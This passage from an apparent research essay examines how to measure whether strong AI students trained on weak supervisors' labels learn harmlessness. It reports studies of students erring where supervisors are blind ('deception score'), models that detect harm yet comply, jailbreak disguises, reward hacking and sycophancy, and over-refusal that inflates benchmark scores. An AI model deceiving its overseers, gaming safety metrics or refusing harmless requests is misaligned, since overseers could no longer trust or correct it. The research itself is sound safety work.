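Students' gains over their supervisors on the original dataset often did not carry over to other datasets. A Qwen student trained in the plain way on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A reward model with a lead that small may have learned little about harm that its supervisor had not already learned.

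The paper's own method, ANCHOR, is based on the assumption that training on one dataset pulls the student towards that dataset's peculiarities. It keeps a frozen copy of the original strong model and penalises the student when its internal representation of a reply moves too far from the copy's. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. When the training data came from UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, it raised the student's lead on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It failed in other cases, and one Qwen student finished 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

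One student in the study had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its original dataset, and another had −1,315.4%. Values like these result when the ceiling's score is very close to the supervisor's. Gold labels don't prevent this, so any PGR should be reported with the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

A change of task format may be harder still. The predictor that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used to select trustworthy weak labels worked across multiple-choice benchmarks, but it did worse when the task format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess. Going from choosing between two replies to writing a refusal is a bigger change than going from one preference dataset to another.

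### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Gold labels can also cover safety-related properties that are not matters of preference. *Generalizing Trust* (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student becomes fairer, more robust or more private than its weak supervisor. Fairness meant that a model predicting people's incomes gave similar results for men and women. Robustness meant that a model classified text correctly even when the text had been restyled or altered to cause mistakes. Privacy depended on how much of a real email a model could reproduce from the email's opening words.

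Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried adding a training term that encourages the property being studied, first for the supervisor alone and then for both models. With the term in both, fairness and both kinds of robustness improved from supervisor to student, but privacy did not. An earlier version of their paper gives the detailed results, mainly for a supervisor with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million, both tiny by current standards.

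With the term added only to the supervisor, the supervisor scored 72% on restyled text and the student scored 75%. On text altered to cause mistakes, the same change raised the supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78%, and the student no longer beat it. Improving the supervisor can therefore make both models more robust while removing the student's lead.

On privacy, the supervisor reproduced 14% of the hidden email text and the student 26%, even with the extra term in both. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute this failure to larger models memorising more of their training data. That explanation is more convincing than blaming generation, although privacy was the only task in which the models generated free text. The strong ceiling was no more private than the weak supervisor, so there was no gap for the student to recover.

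The privacy test is generative but, like chess moves, still has a gold answer, because a program can compare the generated text with the original email. These results therefore widen the range of safety properties that researchers can score exactly, but that range still excludes refusals because they have no gold answer.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The main objection to relying on labelled tasks is that a model may recognise a harmful request and still answer it. High recovery on a classification test would then be weak evidence of how the model responds when someone makes the request.

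The most direct evidence for this comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They measured four abilities separately: producing harmful content, refusing harmful requests, detecting whether a request is harmful and explaining why it is. They then tried to remove one ability at a time by pruning, which here means setting selected weights to zero.

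To find the weights behind a behaviour, the researchers collected responses that show it and estimated how much less likely those responses would become without each weight. They pruned the weights that mattered most, except those also important for ordinary tasks. Removing only about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or at most around 80,000 of Llama-3.1-8B's eight billion, sharply reduced harmful generation.

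The table gives their results for two chat models. "Detection" is the share of harmful prompts that the model called harmful, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless prompts that it called harmful.

| Model | Ability removed | Refusal | Detection | False alarms | Explanation (1–5) | Harmfulness (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 | 0.55* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 | 0.73 |
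| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful generation | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 | 0.04* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 | 0.17* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Detection | 81% | 0% | 0% | 4.5 | 0.07* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful generation | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 | 0.00* |

An asterisk means the researchers started the response with a compliant opening to get past any refusal. They also did this for some of the detection and explanation figures, so small differences between rows are weak evidence. The refusal rates come from ordinary prompts and a keyword search, which is a crude measure, but a fall from 85% to 6% is too large for wording alone to explain.

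After losing refusal, Llama still classified 99% of harmful prompts as harmful but refused only 6% of them. If this altered model were the strong student and the original Llama were the ceiling, a classification test containing only harmful prompts would show full recovery. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts would show some damage, with overall accuracy falling from 98.5% to 80%, but that drop is much smaller than the loss of refusal. The safety classification task that Ye and colleagues used could miss a loss of refusal in the same way.

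A model can also refuse harmful prompts that it doesn't label harmful. After pruning impaired its detection, Qwen labeled none of the harmful prompts harmful but still refused 81% of them. It answered "no" to nearly every detection question, so pruning may have damaged its ability to answer that question more than its underlying ability to recognize harm. Its average accuracy on a set of general benchmarks also fell from 66% to 51%. The Qwen result is weaker evidence than the Llama result, but it shows that a poor detection score doesn't necessarily mean a model will comply.

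The abilities are not fully independent either. A more aggressive way of removing refusal cut Qwen's detection rate to 18%. In Llama, the researchers could not remove detection without damaging the model's general use of language. Refusal can also interfere with measuring detection. After pruning for harmful generation, Qwen declined to answer 91% of detection questions unless the researchers supplied the start of its reply.

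Pruning is artificial, since no weak-to-strong experiment deletes a model's refusal weights. The study shows that a model can recognise harm without refusing, but not how often ordinary training on weak labels produces this result. An experimenter could find out by training students on weak safety labels and measuring both abilities before and after. Until someone does, recovery on detection is weak evidence of recovery on refusal.

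### Using the classifier to train the generator

The reply to this objection is that the classifier never has to refuse anything. In the plan Burns and colleagues describe, one model, the classifier, scores responses and another learns to write responses that score well. It doesn't matter whether the classifier would itself help a poisoner, as long as it gives the poisoner's recipe a low score. Without a good scorer, a developer has no dependable way to train refusal into a model whose responses people can't assess, so measuring how well weak supervision produces scorers is worthwhile on its own.

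This seems right, and it also means that false alarms matter, even though they may look minor on a detection test. A scorer that treats 39% of harmless requests as harmful would train the generator to refuse them. Studies should therefore report the scorer's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, as they should for the generator.

High accuracy on fixed pairs may not be enough. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement learning step, in which the generator trains against the reward model, and they list the reward model's robustness to it as a question for future work. The generator can produce replies unlike any in the test pairs, and training favours whichever ones the reward model overrates. A reward model might be right about 95% of pairs but overrate harmful replies that begin with a long safety warning. If such replies are rare in the test, these errors will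 barely lower its accuracy, but a generator could learn to write such replies all the time.

Even choosing among existing replies is harder than accuracy on pairs suggests. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of 24 reward models on varied preferences, the best result was 69.97% on pairs but only 49.27% when the model had to pick the best of several replies. Part of that drop occurs because the right reply has to beat every alternative instead of just one. *RMGAP* varies the style of replies and not their harmfulness, so its figures may not apply to refusals. But having more alternatives makes the choice harder for refusals too, and a generator in training produces far more of them than any fixed test contains.

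Someone also has to check the trained generator's replies. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes an experiment in which a student trained with DPO on weak models' preferences between fixed replies from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. The preference labels covered only those fixed replies, so they could not score the new ones the student wrote. To find out whether the student's replies had improved, the researchers had GPT-4o compare them and reported a win rate.

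An experimenter could still rely less on that last comparison by developing a method on labelled pairs and using a judge only for the final generator. The pairs would be most informative if they included replies from a strong model trained against an earlier version of the scorer, and if specialists labelled the technical ones. The scorer is most likely to score replies from such a model wrongly.

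## The case for measures that need no ceiling or no judge

PGR for refusals depends on a strong ceiling and a judge, and an experimenter may have good reason to doubt both. The ceiling is only as good as the gold responses used to train it, and the judge's mistakes affect both the numerator and the denominator. A sceptic can fairly argue that dividing one doubtful difference by another gives a precise-looking number that nobody should rely on, and that researchers should report something more modest. People supervising a model far more capable than themselves also won't be able to train a ceiling, so researchers have reason to find out now how well they can measure recovery without one.

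Researchers have tried several such measures. Each removes something, though usually less than it seems to at first.

### Measuring the distance to a perfect score

The simplest way to do without a trained ceiling is to put a perfect score in its place. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this in a study that Anthropic published in August. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open-weight models. One was compliance with *jailbreaks*, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. For each benchmark, the study reports:

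Share of gap closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The 1 in the denominator is a perfect score. Anthropic calls the result the "percentage of safety gap closed". Unlike PGR, it uses a perfect score as its ceiling and the untrained model's score, rather than a weak supervisor's, as its floor. The main experiments had no weak supervisor. The rules barred the agents from copying behaviour from themselves or from any larger model, and most of their methods trained the small model on its own outputs.

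Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares. With three benchmarks, that means multiplying the shares and taking the cube root. Shares of 90%, 60% and 55% give 67%, but shares of 90%, 90% and 0% give 0%, although their ordinary average is 60%. A method therefore gets no credit unless it improves every benchmark.

This measure avoids the extreme values that PGR can take when the ceiling barely beats the supervisor. The study used a model only if its untrained score on every benchmark was below 0.9, so the measure's denominator was always more than 0.1.

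For jailbreaks, the agents worked on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The harmful requests came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and were disguised in three ways: with an added string of text designed to defeat refusals, with a role-play persona and by rewording. The agents' best method, out of 152, closed 67% of the gap. Human safety researchers proposed seven methods without a chance to test and revise them, and the best that preserved general ability closed 10%. The agents' best method also beat the untrained model on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark the agents never saw.

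Across the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the best results ranged from 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). These figures are all probably a little high because, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out, picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores favours methods that were lucky.

### What a perfect score still assumes

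The measure needs no ceiling, but it still needs a judge. The study argues that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. That description fits a multiple-choice test better than a jailbreak test. Some of the study's benchmarks use fixed rules, but a language model grades free text, and responses to jailbreaks are free text. StrongREJECT also relies on a grader with a rubric.

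The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The jailbreak scale gave 1 to a clear refusal, 2 to 4 to a refusal that leaks some hedged help, and 8 to 10 to concrete, usable help. This scale suits refusals better than a yes or no, but a perfect score still depends on Sonnet's judgment. If a judge wrongly fails one good refusal in twenty, a flawless model scores 0.95 and can never close the gap to a perfect score.

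A model can also approach a perfect score by refusing too much. In a follow-up experiment, three teams of agents each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and a separate check rejected methods that made Phi-4-mini refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Without the check, the agents would have had an incentive to pursue the methods that damaged the model most. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the 58% the check required.

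Even the accepted methods did not transfer to other benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested each team's winning method on the refusal benchmarks that team had not worked on, including one for over-refusal, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero. The share of the gap closed on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence about refusals in general, which is a good reason to use several at once, as the main experiments do.

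Closing a larger share of the gap did not always bring better behaviour in the audits either. For deception, the researchers audited several methods on a scale where lower is safer. The top-ranked method scored 5.7 and one from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, a difference well within the margin of error. A method near the bottom closed a positive share of the gap but scored 8.1, significantly worse than the untrained model's 7.5.

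In a weak-to-strong experiment, the main drawback of using a perfect score in place of the ceiling is that it can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to weak supervision. Suppose the supervisor scores 70% and the student 80%. If the ceiling is 82%, PGR is 0.83, and the student has done nearly as well as it would have with good labels. If the ceiling is 98%, PGR is 0.36, and the student has done much worse than it would have with good labels. In both cases, the student has closed the same share of the gap between the supervisor and a perfect score, 0.33.

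The study's last experiment illustrates the difference with real models. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by a general index. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. With the released model as the ceiling instead, the recovered share is 65/72, or about 90%. I would report both the 65% and the 90%, because the first describes how safe the model is and the second how good the training was.

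### Finding where the student's errors fall

PGR counts all errors equally. A student that fails on cases its supervisor understands can have the same PGR as one that fails on cases its supervisor doesn't understand, but the supervisor might notice only the first kind of failure. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured the second kind by studying students that must satisfy two conflicting goals.

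They trained weak supervisors on preference pairs about harmlessness and had them label new pairs for the students. One version of each student learned only from these labels. Another also learned from a conflicting source, which was either a direct reward for harmful predictions or 4,000 labelled pairs about helpfulness. Some pairs that the first version got right, the second got wrong. The *deception score* is the share of these new errors that fall on pairs the strong model knows and the weak supervisor doesn't:

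Deception score = new errors on pairs known only to the strong model / all new errors

A model "knows" a pair if it gives the better reply at least 75% confidence. If the conflicting goal causes 200 new errors, and 80 of them are on pairs that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.40.

With reward models, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. Scores rose with more capable students for a given supervisor and fell with better supervisors for a given student. The pattern also held when students learned only which reply the supervisor preferred, without its confidence, and in tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

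Part of this rise is automatic. As the student becomes more capable, more pairs fall within its knowledge but outside its supervisor's, so more of its errors would fall on those pairs even if the errors were spread at random. Yang and colleagues checked for this with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor and found that the deception score grew faster than those pairs' share of the test set, especially when the student was directly rewarded for harmful predictions. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive their supervisors.

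The evidence better supports a shift in where errors occur than it supports deception. A supervisor's labels are least reliable on pairs outside its knowledge, so the student has the least support for the harmless answer there. A second goal could change the student's answers on those pairs first, even if the student has no representation of the limits of its supervisor's knowledge. Training students only on correct, confident labels did not lower the scores, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right because it also removes all examples from the area the supervisor doesn't know. Passing the labels through a model of intermediate ability helped somewhat, as either explanation would predict.

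The deception score still depends on a ceiling. Yang and colleagues determine which pairs the strong model knows by training it on gold labels, and the resulting model is the standard strong ceiling. They also need gold labels to identify the errors. The score needs no judge only because the students choose between fixed replies, as in other experiments on preference pairs.

### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots

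Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, remove the ceiling by using the student's own confidence. They count errors that the student makes confidently on pairs where its supervisor is unsure:

Blind-spot score = errors with student confidence below 0.5 − τ and supervisor confidence within τ of 0.5 / all student errors

Confidence here means a model's confidence in the reply that humans preferred. The calculation takes the model's average log-probability per token (roughly, per word) for each reply and passes the difference between the two averages through the S-shaped function used for reward models. The main results use a threshold τ of 0.25, so a student's error counts as confident if its typical per-token probability for the rejected reply is more than three times that for the preferred one.

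Suppose the better reply is a refusal and the worse one is a recipe for poison. If the student's averages are −2.4 for the refusal and −1.0 for the recipe, its confidence in the refusal is 0.20. If the supervisor's averages are −1.9 and −1.8, its confidence in the refusal is 0.48. With these values, the pair counts as a blind-spot error.

The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 8 billion as the student. The supervisor learned from human preferences in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it trained on the preferred replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it trained against a reward model built from the human labels. It then labelled new pairs, and the student learned from those labels either by SFT or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but with the supervisor's labels.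 That makes four pipelines, each tested on two datasets with 5,000 human-labelled pairs:

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | Blind-spot score, PKU-SafeRLHF | Blind-spot score, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SFT | RLAIF | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| RLHF | SFT | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The most extreme score was 0.457, meaning that nearly half of that student's errors were confident ones on pairs where the supervisor was unsure. Training both models with reinforcement learning did not cause the same problem on HH-RLHF, where the highest score came from a supervisor trained by SFT. So a pipeline that looks safe on one dataset may not be safe on another.

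A second version of the score also counts the student's confident errors where the supervisor was confidently wrong too. On HH-RLHF, this raises the score for RLHF followed by RLAIF from 0.073 to 0.300, so the supervisor shared most of that student's confident errors. For SFT followed by RLAIF, the score rises only from 0.162 to 0.238. PGR can't distinguish errors a student shares with its supervisor from those made where the supervisor has no firm view.

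Osooli and colleagues also looked for an early warning of blind-spot errors. The best candidate was the variance of the student's confidence, estimated from three repeated rounds of labelling by the supervisor. Across settings, its rank correlation with the blind-spot score was 0.929 (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.893 without the extreme case.

These correlations are high, but they come from only eight settings, which are not independent because they share the same two base models and reuse each kind of supervisor. The relationship may also be partly built in, because a student whose confidence varies more has more chances to be confidently wrong. The paper treats the result as exploratory, which seems right.

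A more basic problem is that the students did about as well as guessing. They were wrong on between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 pairs, an accuracy of 44% to 53%. Either they had learned little about harmlessness or average log-probability is a poor way to read their preferences. In both cases, it is hard to draw conclusions from their errors about a student that has learned something from weak supervision.

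The extreme case also needs rechecking because two supplementary tables contradict each other. One gives that student's confidence a standard deviation of 0.117 across the 5,000 pairs. The other lists 898 errors with confidence below 0.2, 462 of them below 0.1, and those errors alone would make the standard deviation at least 0.15.

The blind-spot score removes the ceiling, but without a gold-trained strong model for comparison, there is no evidence that the student could have got the blind-spot pairs right. The student may instead be overconfident. The score is also a share of the student's errors, not of all pairs, so it should be reported with the number of errors and the number in blind spots. For example, a student with 10 errors, 5 in blind spots, scores 0.5, while one with 1,000 errors, 100 in blind spots, scores 0.1.

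The score also needs labels. Osooli and colleagues use human preferences to decide which answers are errors, and the student never writes a reply. Applying the score to generated refusals would require someone to label each new response, so a judge would still be necessary.

### Checking whether decisions agree

Consistency checks need no gold labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes them for decisions that people can't verify. A chess engine should not give opposing evaluations to two equivalent positions. A bail model should not switch from detaining a defendant to releasing them when a felony is added to their record. Either result shows that the model has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the correct evaluation or bail decision.

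To test refusals, an experimenter could ask a model "How can I poison my neighbour's dog without getting caught?" and, in a separate conversation, "What's an undetectable way to poison the dog next door?" The two requests differ only in wording, so the model should refuse both or answer both. The experimenter could also add information to a request. If a model declines to say how much chocolate is dangerous for a dog, it should still decline after the user adds that they want the dog dead.

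If two requests really call for the same decision and the model decides differently, at least one decision is wrong. Disagreements within such pairs therefore give a lower bound on the number of mistakes. If the decisions differ in 18% of pairs, at least 9% of all the decisions are wrong, even if nobody can say which ones. This bound needs no ceiling, and the only human judgment it needs about the requests is that they mean the same thing.

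A judge no longer has to decide whether the model should have refused, but it still has to recognise whether the model did refuse, and the refusal detector in *Enmo Safety* made errors at that task. If a judge misreads 5% of responses at random, a perfectly consistent model will appear inconsistent on 9.5% of pairs. The experimenter could ask the model for a one-word decision instead, but Orgad and colleagues showed that a model can call a request harmful and then answer it.

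The larger problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. A model that gives poisoning instructions however the user asks is perfectly consistent on harmful requests, and so is one that always refuses. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests, with its failures falling at random on particular wordings, makes the same decision on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of pairs of wordings. It has a worse consistency score than the model that always answers, even though it is far safer.

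This weakness is especially serious in weak-to-strong experiments. Suppose a weak supervisor treats killing a Python process as violent and refuses to help with it, however the request is worded. A student that learns the same rule will pass every paraphrase check. Consistency checks can detect a student that has picked up its supervisor's random mistakes, but they miss a systematic mistake that the student has learned thoroughly. Training on consistency may make matters worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite evidence that it can reinforce a model's existing misaligned tendencies, which is why their agents had to address all ten failures together when working on Opus.

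Consistency is a better measure of honesty than of whether a refusal is right. MASK, one of the deception benchmarks in the same study, counts a statement as a lie if the model, under pressure, contradicts what it says it believes in a neutral setting. A sincere but mistaken model passes, as it should, because it isn't lying. But whether a refusal is right depends on what the response would help someone do, and comparing a model's answers with each other can't establish that.

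## How judge errors change the recovered share

How much a judge's mistakes distort PGR depends mainly on how evenly they are spread across the three models. PGR can be exactly right even when the judge is often wrong, but a judge that is only slightly less accurate on the student's responses than on the other models' can make a mediocre result look good.

### When the errors cancel

Let *p* be a model's true safe-response rate. Let *t* be the chance that the judge calls a safe response safe, and *f* the chance that it calls an unsafe response safe. A perfect judge has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0. The rate that the judge reports is then:

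Measured rate = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*

If *t* and *f* are the same for two models, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes *f* and leaves (*t* − *f*) times the true difference. PGR divides one such difference by another, so (*t* − *f*) cancels as well.

Suppose the true rates are 0.60 for the weak supervisor, 0.75 for the student and 0.90 for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 0.50. A judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 gives measured rates of 0.62, 0.725 and 0.83. All three are wrong, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling has shrunk from 30 points to 21, but PGR is still 0.105/0.21, or 0.50.

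This only works if *t* is greater than *f*. If they are equal, all three models get the same measured rate and PGR is zero divided by zero. If *t* is smaller, safer models get lower scores, but PGR is still correct because both differences change sign. A normal-looking PGR can therefore come from a judge that ranks the models backwards.

That can happen with a fairly good judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a yes-or-no classification task in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy. Say the judge is right on 80 prompts out of 100, the student on those 80 and 5 more, and the ceiling on those 80 and 15 more. The student disagrees with the judge on 5 prompts and scores 95, while the more accurate ceiling disagrees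 on 15 and scores 85. If the weak supervisor is also the judge, it scores 100. PGR is 0.33 whether it is computed from these scores or the true ones, so the reversal is visible only in the raw scores.

### When the errors don't cancel

Now suppose *f* rises to 0.5 for the student alone, while everything else stays the same. The student's measured rate becomes 0.80, and PGR increases from 0.50 to 0.86.

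The same judge with the same instructions can produce differential judge error without favouring the student, because the two models fail in different ways. For example, the judge might miss 80% of harmful answers that open with a disclaimer and 5% of all other harmful answers. If 20% of the supervisor's harmful answers and 60% of the student's open with a disclaimer, *f* is 0.20 for the supervisor and 0.50 for the student. A student that has learned the wording of refusals better than it has learned to refuse would fit this pattern.

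When the judge treats only the student differently, the change in PGR is:

Change in PGR = [*p* × (change in *t*) + (1 − *p*) × (change in *f*)] / [(*t* − *f*) × true gap]

Here *p* is the student's true rate, and *t* and *f* in the denominator are the judge's values for the other two models. In the example, the change is (0.25 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3), or 0.36. If the judge had been perfect on the other two models, the same rise of 0.3 in *f* would have added only 0.25. Evenly spread errors therefore do some harm, because they shrink the measured gap, which magnifies any uneven error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the same magnification affects any comparison of two models that relies on one shared estimate of the judge's error rates. The difference *t* − *f* is called Youden's *J*, and the bias is proportional to 1/*J*.

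The effect also depends on which models the judge grades leniently. In the table, *f* is 0.5 for the models named in the first column and 0.2 for the rest.

| Judge is lenient towards | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.725 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor | 0.74 | 0.725 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Student | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Ceiling | 0.62 | 0.725 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
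| Student and ceiling | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Leniency towards the supervisor distorts the recovered share most because 40% of the supervisor's responses are unsafe, which gives the judge the most chances to err. The last row may be the most realistic because the student and the ceiling start from the same strong model, so a judge that gives too much credit for fluent writing would probably overrate both.

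All of this can happen even when a judge usually agrees with human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that a judge that agrees with the true labels on a share *r* of responses can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. If the judge has 95% agreement on each of the three models, each score could be up to 5 percentage points too high or too low. PGR in the example could then be anything from 0.17 to 0.83.

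### Sampling error and small gaps

Sampling error remains even with a perfect judge. If *V* stands for the variance of each measured rate, then approximately:

Variance of PGR = [*V*(student) + PGR² × *V*(ceiling) + (1 − PGR)² × *V*(supervisor)] / gap²

With 300 independent prompts per model and the same true rates, the standard error of PGR is 0.10, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.70. The judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 adds no bias but raises the standard error to 0.15. Getting back to 0.10 would require more than twice as many prompts.

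All three models usually answer the same prompts, which tends to reduce the error because a hard set of prompts lowers all three scores together. This helps only if the analysis keeps the three responses to each prompt together, as Fiedler recommends for comparisons of two models.

The gap in the denominator matters more than anything else in the formula. If the true rates are 0.75, 0.765 and 0.78, PGR is again 0.50, but the gap is a tenth as large and the standard error is about 1.0. In roughly one experiment in five, the ceiling would score below the supervisor by chance, and the sign of PGR would then be meaningless. The smaller gap also magnifies the effect of judge errors. Raising *f* to 0.5 for the student alone would lift PGR from 0.50 to 3.86.

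PGR also tends to be highest when the gap is small. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used AlexNet supervisors trained for different lengths of time and found that PGR was high when the supervisor was close to the ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in chess, where PGR could exceed 40% for small gaps but was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. The effect is probably real, since a nearly adequate supervisor makes fewer mistakes for the student to copy. But the settings with the highest PGR may therefore also be those where PGR is least certain, and PGRs from experiments with very different gaps are hard to compare.

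An experimenter with many small test sets can avoid part of this problem by averaging each model's score across the sets and then computing a single PGR. Averaging the separate PGRs would let one set with a tiny gap dominate the result.

### Rewards and win rates

With reward scores, PGR also depends on the scale. In the earlier example, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gave a PGR of 0.33 before applying the S-shaped function and 0.51 after. Neither figure is the correct one, because reward models learn from comparisons, which determine how much higher one reply should score than another but not whether a step from 0 to 1 improves safety as much as a step from 2 to 3.

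PGR needs a score for each model, so it can't be computed directly from a pairwise win rate, which describes two models together. This limits the use of pairwise comparisons here, even though *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicts that they will be more stable than single scores when the judge model changes.

Win rates against one fixed opponent supply those scores, but PGR then depends on the opponent. Suppose the models have strengths of 0, 1 and 3, and the S-shaped function turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning:

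| Fixed opponent | Supervisor's win rate | Student's win rate | Ceiling's win rate | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak supervisor | 50% | 73% | 95% | 0.51 |
| The strong ceiling | 5% | 12% | 50% | 0.16 |

Win rates depend on the opponent, and a model wins half the time against itself. The supervisor is a poor opponent for separating good models because the student and the ceiling both beat it easily, which makes the student look close to the ceiling. If the ceiling is the opponent, the student and the supervisor look alike, since both lose nearly every time. An experimenter who has only win rates should name the opponent before the experiment starts and show that the conclusion holds with a different one.

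### Correcting each model's rate

If the experimenter knows *t* and *f*, the equation for the measured rate can run in reverse:

Corrected rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges. The experimenter estimates *t* and *f* by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of responses, called the *calibration set*.

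For the student in the example, (0.80 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) gives the true rate of 0.75. The correction must use the student's own *t* and *f*. Using one pair of values for all three models subtracts the same number from every rate and divides by the same number, and both numbers cancel in PGR. The PGR would stay at the wrong value of 0.86, even though the paper could truthfully say it had corrected for judge error.

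Fiedler reports a case where applying the same correction to two models made the comparison between them less accurate. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions with written reasoning. The judge, Mistral Large, saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one, so its decisions could be checked against the answer key. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction based on Qwen's responses alone put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval well below zero. If Gemma had been the student and Qwen the supervisor, a positive recovery would have appeared negative, and the correction would have made it more negative.

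Separate corrections removed the confident error but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. Each correction divides by *t* − *f*, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so any sampling error in the measured rate or in the estimates of *t* and *f* becomes about eleven times larger.

The correction can also fail. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which a judge monitoring customer-transaction agents flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. With nothing flagged, the corrected number of defects is zero or negative. Similarly, if a judge passed all of a strong ceiling's responses, the ceiling's corrected safe-response rate would be at least 100%, however many harmful responses the judge had missed.

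### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't estimate *t* and *f* at all. People label a small random sample of one model's responses, and the judge labels those and many more. The estimate is:

Estimated rate = human rate on the sample + (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 100 randomly sampled student responses and call 72 of them safe. The judge calls 78 of the same 100 safe, and 80% of the unlabeled responses. The sample seems to have been slightly less safe than the rest, so the estimate is 0.72 + (0.80 − 0.78), or 0.74. The judge's general leniency cancels out because it raises both of its rates. PPI++, a refinement of this method, multiplies the difference in brackets by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's labels don't help predict the human ones,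 the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be for yes-or-no labels. In the running example, suppose people label 100 random responses from each model, the judge reads an unlimited number of others, and *f* is 0.5 for the student and 0.2 for the other two models. The standard error of PGR is then about 0.32 with separate Rogan–Gladen corrections, 0.15 with PPI++, and 0.17 with the 300 human labels alone.

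So the Rogan–Gladen correction would be worse here than using human labels alone, and Lee and colleagues find that this is common. By their formula, a judge that is right about 90% of safe responses and 90% of unsafe ones improves on human labels alone only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and a ceiling of 90% is outside that range. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbots, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

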